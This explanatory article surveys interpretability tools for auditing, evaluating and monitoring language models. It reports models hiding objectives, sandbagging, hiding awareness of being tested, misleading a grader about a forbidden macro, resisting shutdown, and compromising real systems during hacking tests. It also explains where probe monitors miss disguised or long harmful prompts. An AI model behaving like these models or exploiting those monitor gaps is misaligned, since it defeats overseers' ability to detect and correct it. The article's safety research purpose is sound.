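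Four teams are too few to show how much each technique contributed, and no team can play twice, so Anthropic had AI agents play the game instead. These are language models that choose and run their own tests, here by chatting with the suspect model, searching its training data and inspecting its features. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. A program that pooled the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. If agents failed independently, at least one in a group of four would find the objective 43 per cent of the time, so the agents probably tended to fail in similar ways, or the program didn't always identify the right answer. The agent may also do worse in other games, because Anthropic developed it on this one.

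Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning, but the two methods overlapped more than they seem to. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the suspect model, and failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have been mainly an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. That would still be useful to a developer who has the training data, but it would probably miss an objective that a model had pieced together from many documents, none of which stated it.

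### Tools that describe activations in words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one on a model that plays the game Taboo, where it must get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle revealed both the game and the word.

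A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. It uses two language models, both initialised as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the second turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but the intermediate step is a few hundred words instead of a list of features. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. This objective doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable, so the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude to make the text readable.

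They then tried the NLA on the hidden-objective game, training it on general text without the Oxford documents. Agents that used it could find the objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found that the NLA described the model's activations at that point in terms of known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text gave no reliable improvement. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the suspect model, which had already learned from the documents. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy.

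The agents succeeded with very low coverage. The NLA read a single layer, just before the middle of the network, and the revealing descriptions appeared most often at one position, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Nobody had to explain how the model chose its answers or what the other layers did. But the choice of layer mattered a great deal, because descriptions from an NLA that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, which would be expensive because training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

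The main objection to both tools is that the sentences they produce may be made up. NLAs make false claims about the text the model is reading at a substantial rate, and more training doesn't reduce it. One NLA described a passage about Korean history and named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several positions are more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description tends to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this test is too noisy to determine whether a particular claim is true.

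These checks all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care more about claims concerning what the model believes or intends, which nobody can check that way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the related problem that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and work out its answer from that text. A correct answer would then be no evidence that the suspect model had the same thought.

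The question put to an oracle also hints at the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle to explain a model's answer to someone who wanted to bypass electronic locks, and it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10 per cent. NLAs avoid this problem, but they may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a back door.

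Auditors searching for a hidden objective can use even an unreliable description as a lead, because they can test it. If an NLA's description mentions reward models, they can ask the suspect model for recipes, medical advice and poems and see whether the pattern holds. The descriptions are much weaker evidence for certifying that a model has no hidden objective, since an NLA might omit it.

### Benchmarks of implanted flaws

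Testing a tool on one implanted objective can't show how well it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers implanted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training had the models imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

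With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58 per cent. It had a second language model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The effect of the tools that did use internals depended on how the models were trained.

| Behaviour implanted through | Training against confession | Average effect of five internal tools on success |
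|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2 to 46.9 per cent |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none, at about 34 per cent |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

A tool can lower the success rate by giving the agent false leads. Steering the models towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

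Internal tools did help in particular cases. One model is sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user discusses specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which showed features for AI governance that led it to ask about policy, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two text-based tools.

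Even when the tool found relevant evidence, the agent sometimes failed to recognise what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. In that model, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Internal methods also had modest results on two other benchmarks. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. For example, a model would adapt its answers to a female user but claim not to know her gender. In all three settings, the most effective methods were based on prefilling, in which auditors write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue.

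*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given its age, colour and power. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions. When the models explained their rules truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whereas the agent needed to know which facts affected the decision.

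### An audit that failed

In all these tests the auditors could assume that something was wrong with the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic by including models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as a tendency to use double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

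After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. It relied too heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the red team defeated both methods by training the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model.

Probes for deception did better, correctly flagging one of the sandbagging models on many of the tests. But they also reacted to quirks of models that weren't sandbagging, and the team found the results hard to trust.

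In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. This was the most effective detection method the team tried, and it requires no understanding of the network. But it also improved some of the innocent models, and the team's final score was still only two out of five. The result shows that auditors with access to a model's internals can do worse than chance when someone has prepared the models to fool them, but it comes from one blue team and a small number of models, so it doesn't give a reliable failure rate.

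### Audits before release

AI companies publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. In its cards from 2026, Anthropic reports using internal methods to investigate particular puzzles.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs showed the model becoming fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. The auditors suspected faulty training data, then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

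In another test, a calculator tool was set up to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLAs suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and had trusted its own result. Deception appeared in the NLA explanations only when the model gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph also showed that the model was relying on its earlier calculation.

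The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying case. During training, the model was told not to use a macro (a shortcut for a series of commands), but it used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. The NLAs described the model as thinking about how to mislead a grader, although nothing like this appeared in its written output.

These findings are about single acts or their causes, and none shows that a model is safe. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, observe that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026, use interpretability on questions where nobody knows the true answer, such as whether a model privately suspects it is being tested or has negative emotions that it doesn't express. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

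Karvonen and colleagues also examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the answers in Russian and the ignored calculator. When they described each behaviour to Claude Opus without giving its cause, Claude could guess the cause in every case. These cases are therefore poor evidence that NLAs find causes that people or AI systems would otherwise overlook. An NLA might still save auditors time by picking out the right guess from several plausible ones.

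### Are implanted flaws easier to find?

The main doubt about auditing games is that they may overstate what low coverage can achieve. Researchers usually implant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model (training it further) on a narrow set of examples. Julian Minder and colleagues found that this leaves clear traces in the activations. If auditors average the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, magnify it, and add it back while the model is generating text, the model will often start to produce text about the implanted subject. In the detection formula, such a flaw has a great many revealing parts, whereas a flaw that arose gradually in ordinary training might have few.

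Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that succeed in auditing games also help with natural behaviours. They collected thousands of odd responses to realistic prompts and found the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B stated the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

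An agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions, for two target models and with agents from three companies. The researchers think this is because explaining a natural behaviour requires knowing how concepts are connected, not just which ones are present. An implanted secret shows up as a concept unrelated to the context, such as "tree" in a conversation that never mentions trees. A natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, where the auditor can already see every relevant concept. The NLA's descriptions stated a connection between these concepts for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed a behaviour.

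This is strong evidence against using these tools to explain everyday mistakes, but weaker evidence against using them to find hidden objectives. An objective that a model pursues in many different conversations could also show up as a concept that doesn't belong in them, even if the objective arose naturally. The experiment also excluded tools that change the activations, because using them would have been too close to running the edit itself.

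Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the doubt more directly. A model organism is a model that researchers have given a flaw so that they can study that flaw. They built 61 of these from two small language models, using seven training methods and three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each family, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often.

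How easily the internal tools could find a quirk still varied greatly with the training method. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards, which often made it harder to find. Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Most other patterns changed from one quirk or tool to the next, so a high score on one set of model organisms is weak evidence of how well a tool will do on another.

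Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that crude implanting can also make a flaw harder to find, because narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. They re-examined 19 of the organisms from the *Lottery* study with the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a network into the words they would predict at the end. The closer an organism's general knowledge was to the original model's, the more clearly its quirk appeared (correlation 0.76). When they retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, the logit lens results improved most for the models that recovered most of their general ability.

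These results are correlations for one tool on small models, and they don't cancel the findings about realistic training. They do mean that the bias can run in either direction. Wang and colleagues suggest making organisms more realistic by averaging their weights with the original model's,

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*₁,

where *W*₀ is the original, *W*₁ is the altered model, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller *q* preserves more of the original's abilities but weakens the flaw.

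Deliberate concealment can also make an implanted flaw harder to find than a natural one. A red team trying to beat the auditors trained the sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues say that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that sandbag by accident. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its written reasoning, but a model trained to sandbag can do so without reasoning about it.

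Nobody yet knows which kind of implanted flaw most resembles the ones that matter, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds. In their benchmark, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. At those rates, a search that found nothing would reduce the odds of a hidden flaw by about half for the easiest kind and by less than a quarter for the hardest, even if auditors could check all ten of an agent's guesses perfectly.

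## Alignment evaluation and explaining a single act

Auditors searching for a hidden objective have to consider almost any goal a model might have. Alignment evaluation and incident investigation, two other uses of interpretability, start from narrower questions. Evaluators ask how a model behaves when it doesn't represent its situation as a test, and investigators ask why a model did one particular thing.

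Developers usually evaluate alignment by putting a model in an invented situation, such as one where it could delete evidence against itself, and counting how often it misbehaves. This count can be misleading if the model recognises that it is in a test (evaluation awareness), because models that say they are in a test rarely do anything harmful. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

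If developers discard only the runs in which a model mentions a test, they may keep others in which it recognised the test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up the subject itself in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

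### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took no misaligned actions in 100 honeypots, which are invented situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. In over 80 per cent of them, the model also wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them.

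The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with an earlier stage of its training. Features for fake and fictional content were among those that had strengthened most on the tests. The researchers then suppressed these features to see whether they affected the model's behaviour.

They assembled 14 steering vectors. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two opposing prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

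They then ran the tests again, replacing the activations *h* at every token with *h* − *λv*, where *v* is the vector and *λ* sets the strength of the change. They chose *λ* by trial and error, because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the model produce nonsense. They looked for a large effect on behaviour that left the model coherent, and excluded garbled answers.

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The most effective ones raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0 to 8 or 9 per cent, but most raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent or left it at 0. In one case the model deleted files that would have incriminated it, which it had refused to do before. The model hadn't mentioned a test when it refused, so unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

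Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen autoencoder features. These reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the direction mattered, at least for the ten non-random autoencoder features, which were the same size as the random ones. The control is a poorer match for the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because those varied in size. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector was one of these. Its measured effect is also probably somewhat too high, because it was the highest of 14 results on only 100 prompts.

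The effect depended on the test as well.

| Test | Runs in which the unsteered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80 per cent | 0 | At most 8–9 per cent |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100 per cent | 0 | At most a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10 per cent | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind says that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's results support a weaker conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40 per cent of the research sabotage tests, and suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness brought back only a small part of that misbehaviour. Anthropic therefore thinks that awareness explains some of the improvement over Sonnet 4 and that the rest is real.

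Anthropic also found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, though it says its experiments can't rule this out. Recognising a test may simply prompt a model to follow its principles. When steered, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading situations, and didn't pursue goals of its own. But even a harmless mechanism of this kind would make a model look safer in tests than it is in use.

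### What the method leaves unexplained

This use requires us to understand very little of the network. The researchers only had to change one direction at a time and measure the effect. They didn't know how the model recognised tests or how recognising them affected its choices. The features they had identified accounted for only a small part of the variation in whether the model mentioned a test or misbehaved.

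The method fails only if the residual contains either another representation of the test that still affects behaviour or some unwanted effect of the vector itself. The first would make the measured rate of misbehaviour too low, while the second could make it too high. Suppose steering leaves the model aware of the test in half of the runs, and the model never misbehaves when it is aware. A measured rate of 8 per cent would then mean that it misbehaves in 16 per cent of the runs where it is unaware. But if the vector also weakens the model's ethical reasoning, the true rate could be well below 8 per cent.

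Anthropic acknowledges the second possibility, that a vector might combine a direction for awareness with one for ethical behaviour, although neither the prompts nor the features' labels refer to ethics. The model deleted the files without discussing it, which is unusual for its misbehaviour in these tests. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without weighing it, or may just have damaged its reasoning.

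A vector that affects evaluation awareness may also represent other things. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with vectors for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with vectors for scheming.

To check whether steering reveals how a model would behave in real use, researchers need a model whose behaviour in real use they already know. Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda trained one. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model adds type hints to Python code (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) only during evaluations, and treats any work for a particular fictional company as an evaluation. Steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints. The steering vector came from 16 pairs of prompts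 that contrasted phrases like "You are talking to a real user" with phrases like "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

This is direct evidence that steering can bring back a model's ordinary behaviour when the researchers know what that behaviour is. But adding type hints is a simple habit the researchers trained into the model, whereas refusing to delete evidence may depend on awareness in more complicated ways.

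Donnelly and colleagues tested the same vector on a different model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign shows which prompts the model still recognises as evaluations after steering. On a set of harmful requests, steering towards deployment reduced the share of answers with the sign from 5.0 to 0.2 per cent. The questions that looked most like a test came from MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions. On these, steering reduced the share only from 99.7 to 90.6 per cent, so most of the awareness remained.

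An instruction saying that the interaction was not an evaluation worked better and brought the rate below 1 per cent on every set of questions tried. A more suspicious model might not believe such an instruction, or might take it as evidence of a test. The § model is also a poor substitute for a more suspicious model in an alignment test, because it responds to the format of exam questions but hardly at all to signs that a request has a hidden purpose.

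Researchers can't yet use a model's activations to verify that awareness has gone. Donnelly and colleagues tried probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often each method gave a higher score to a prompt that produced the sign than to one that did not. The best version of each method had a median between 63 and 72 per cent across four sets of prompts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

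A model's statements about tests are an even less reliable check. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in each of six open models that separated test questions from ordinary conversations fairly well. But a prompt's position along that direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (the correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer). Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side did make the four steered models mention tests more often. So a direction can influence what a model says without being a good measure of what it has recognised. When Anthropic's vectors suppressed mentions of tests, the model may still have recognised them.

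### The method in later system cards

Anthropic has continued to use the method. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that model's card, which reports that suppressing awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set up the model. The suppression had limited effects on other tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports a modest effect on deception and on leaving out important information, slightly larger than in earlier models.

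The Opus 4.6 result has two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggested. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with a real criminal. Steering would then remove a defence that the model has in ordinary use, making it look more dangerous than it is. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to test. Developers could, for example, compare the steered and ordinary models' answers to real requests later identified as attempted misuse.

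The problem persists in later models. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions evaluations significantly more than earlier ones did, and the card for Mythos 5 reports that the model has significant awareness of being evaluated, which it does not always verbalise.

Despite these doubts, steering is useful as a warning. If a model behaves perfectly in its tests but misbehaves when steered, developers have a reason to build more realistic tests and check whether it misbehaves in them without steering. If the steered model still behaves well, that is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

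### Why models resisted shutdown

Explaining a single act also requires only a narrow claim, and investigators can sometimes establish it without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotage their shutdown mechanism. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated whether this came from a drive to survive or from unclear instructions.

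In the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solves mathematics problems on a computer and runs a command to request each new one. When it requests the third, a message warns that the next request will shut the machine down. The model can't both obey and finish its task. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so even looking around the file system first counted as resistance. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

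| Version of the experiment | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the initial instructions | 7 per cent |
| The instructions say that the model must allow a shutdown | 84 per cent |
| The instructions also say that this takes priority over everything else | 100 per cent |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100 per cent |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished the task | 100 per cent |

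The team got the idea for the third version from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Whenever the model resisted after being explicitly told to allow shutdown, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the task or at least save its progress. If this was the reason, removing the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown should stop the resistance, and it did. If the model had a strong drive to survive, it should have resisted when it learned that it would be wiped. The same instructions stopped the resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

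The study used no evidence from the model's internals. Google DeepMind explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that internal methods took a lot of resources to apply to a model of this size, so the team started by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompts, and stopped there because that worked.

Palisade, however, couldn't eliminate the resistance with clearer instructions. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, it tried successively clearer wordings, the last of which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". These reduced the resistance but didn't end it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which also showed that the wording matters. Surprisingly,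 models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's study objected that unclear instructions and self-preservation aren't really alternatives, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its mathematics has worked out that being switched off would interfere with its goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, and explicit instructions may not always outweigh it. A member of the team replied that explaining the results requires only the narrower reasoning that shutdown interferes with one particular task. The results don't rule out a general tendency to self-preservation, but they provide no evidence for one.

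Both could be right, because they are answering different questions. The prompt changes are strong evidence about what caused the resistance in this experiment. The commenter wants to know what a more capable model would do on a longer task with no instruction about shutdown, and explaining these acts can't answer that.

Evaluation awareness is also a problem for the experiment. In 89 per cent of the runs in which the model resisted despite the instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. If a model treats the shutdown as a puzzle, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real shutdown.

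### Incidents in 2026

Google DeepMind could repeat its experiment thousands of times, but developers investigating a real incident usually have a record of only one run. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

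Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes two of the cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but broke into the website of a real one with the same name. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. The Record reports that in the third case, an internal research model compromised a real company, then recognised that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

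Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic says the models tend to disregard or misread such evidence and to pursue tasks recklessly. Believing the situation was a test seems to have made Mythos 5 behave worse here, whereas it made Sonnet 4.5 behave better in the honeypots.

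It is hard to tell whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. It could have been honestly mistaken, or have adopted the belief because doing so allowed it to continue. Internal evidence could help distinguish these possibilities. Investigators could replay the run up to the upload, suppress the representation of a simulation as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the model still uploads the package. If it doesn't, the belief probably contributed to the upload. If it does, either the belief was an excuse or the suppression was incomplete.

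Anthropic's Mythos 5 card reports that in other tests, when the model does something similarly reckless for a user, its activations indicate that it is aware the action is transgressive. This makes ignorance of the rules a less likely explanation for reckless acts in general. But it doesn't settle the PyPI case, because a model could represent an action as forbidden and also as taking place in a simulation, where it would harm nobody.

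### When one act takes thousands of steps

The ignored calculator and the other cases in Anthropic's system cards concerned short stretches of text, but an act like the upload to PyPI follows a long chain of reasoning and many tool calls. A language model runs its whole network once for every token it writes. If it has 60 layers and writes 5,000 tokens before acting, the act depends on 300,000 layer computations, while an attribution graph typically explains the choice of only one token.

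Developers who have the complete text can recompute all of these activations, since the text and the weights determine them, but it is hard to know which ones to examine. Google DeepMind says that most mechanistic interpretability methods implicitly deal with a single run of the network and don't extend to models that reason at length.

Random sampling makes a single act harder to explain. Suppose a model gives the word "wait" a 30 per cent probability and the random draw selects it. The model then reconsiders its plan and decides to misbehave. Its activations can explain why "wait" had a 30 per cent chance, but nothing in the network explains why the draw selected it. Investigators therefore have to explain both how likely the act was and how it came about in this run.

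Google DeepMind's team has supervised work that looks for the sentences that matter most. Researchers stop the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model continue many times, and do the same from just after it. If *A* is the act and *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ are the first *i* sentences, the importance of sentence *i* is

*I*ᵢ = *P*(*A* | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ) − *P*(*A* | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁).

With luck, a few sentences account for most of the change, and researchers can examine the activations there with ordinary interpretability tools. For 200 sentences, sampling 100 continuations from the start and 100 after each sentence takes 20,100 continuations. If the act involves tools, researchers also have to recreate the files, websites and error messages the model would encounter in each continuation.

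Even then, they would miss small effects. When *P*(*A*) is around 50 per cent, the difference between two estimates based on 100 continuations each has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only sentences that change the probability by about 14 points or more stand out clearly. Suppose a hidden goal multiplies the odds of the act by 1.02 at each of the 200 sentences. No single sentence would change the probability by more than about half a percentage point, but together they would multiply the odds by more than 50.

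To explain such an act from the model's internals, investigators would have to find the same small influence at many points in the run, which could require examining much of the network. They might avoid this if the influence came from the prompt, because they could edit the prompt and measure the effect on the whole run, as in the shutdown study. If it came from a goal the model learned in training, there would be no sentence to edit, and they would first have to find where the model represents the goal.

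## Monitoring a model while it runs

A monitor has to check every conversation as it happens, so it must be fast and use little compute, whereas investigators can spend weeks on a single act. Its task is also narrower, such as detecting whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model has just lied. A probe can often do this.

### How a probe works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They run Gemini 2.5 Flash on each prompt in a labelled set of harmful and harmless ones and record the activations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ of its *n* tokens at one layer near the middle of the model. The simplest probe scores each token, averages the scores and adds a constant:

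*s* = (*w*·*x*₁ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)/*n* + *b*.

Training fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful prompts tend to score higher than harmless ones, and the probe flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more harmful prompts.

Probes take almost no extra computation, because they use activations the model has already computed to answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. Reading the same text with a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Anthropic's earlier monitors were separate language models, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model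 they protected.

### Few parts, many inputs

Cunningham and colleagues' best probe uses the activations of every layer and does worse with fewer, but nobody has to explain what those layers do. The difficulty is making the probe reliable on every kind of input it will receive.

Long prompts are hard to monitor with a probe that scores each token. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 5, is in the middle of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1. The average score is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest score instead would find the request, but then a single high-scoring harmless token would be enough to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores high, the probe will raise a false alarm on about 59 per cent of harmless prompts of this length.

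Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and found both problems when they tested them on long ones. Their solution was to average over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. (The probes in the table also differ in other ways, such as how they weight the tokens.)

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
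|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7 per cent | 99.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4 per cent | 0 | 44.0 per cent |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6 per cent | 6.1 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

A probe that did well on short prompts was useless on long ones, even though the network and the thing to be detected were the same. Knowing more about the network's other parts would hardly have helped. Training the probe on long prompts did help, but made training 22 times more expensive.

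The error rate also depends on the kind of prompt, which a single average would not show. The ten-token probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about computer security, such as how a famous data breach worked. It missed 42 per cent of disguised harmful requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent.

Developers also have to decide in advance what to monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations, and on real ones the probes worked about as well as medium-sized language models did. But according to the paper, using a separate probe for each danger leaves a blind spot for any danger nobody thought of.

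### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a model has a million conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and a probe detects 90 per cent of harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 9 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes more than 800 hours.

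In general, if a share *p* of conversations is harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Improving *d* from 90 to 100 per cent would add only one correct flag in this example. To make half the flags correct, developers would have to reduce *a* from 1 per cent to about 0.0009 per cent, or one false alarm in 110,000 harmless conversations. They would also need to test the monitor on a huge number of harmless conversations to confirm a rate that low.

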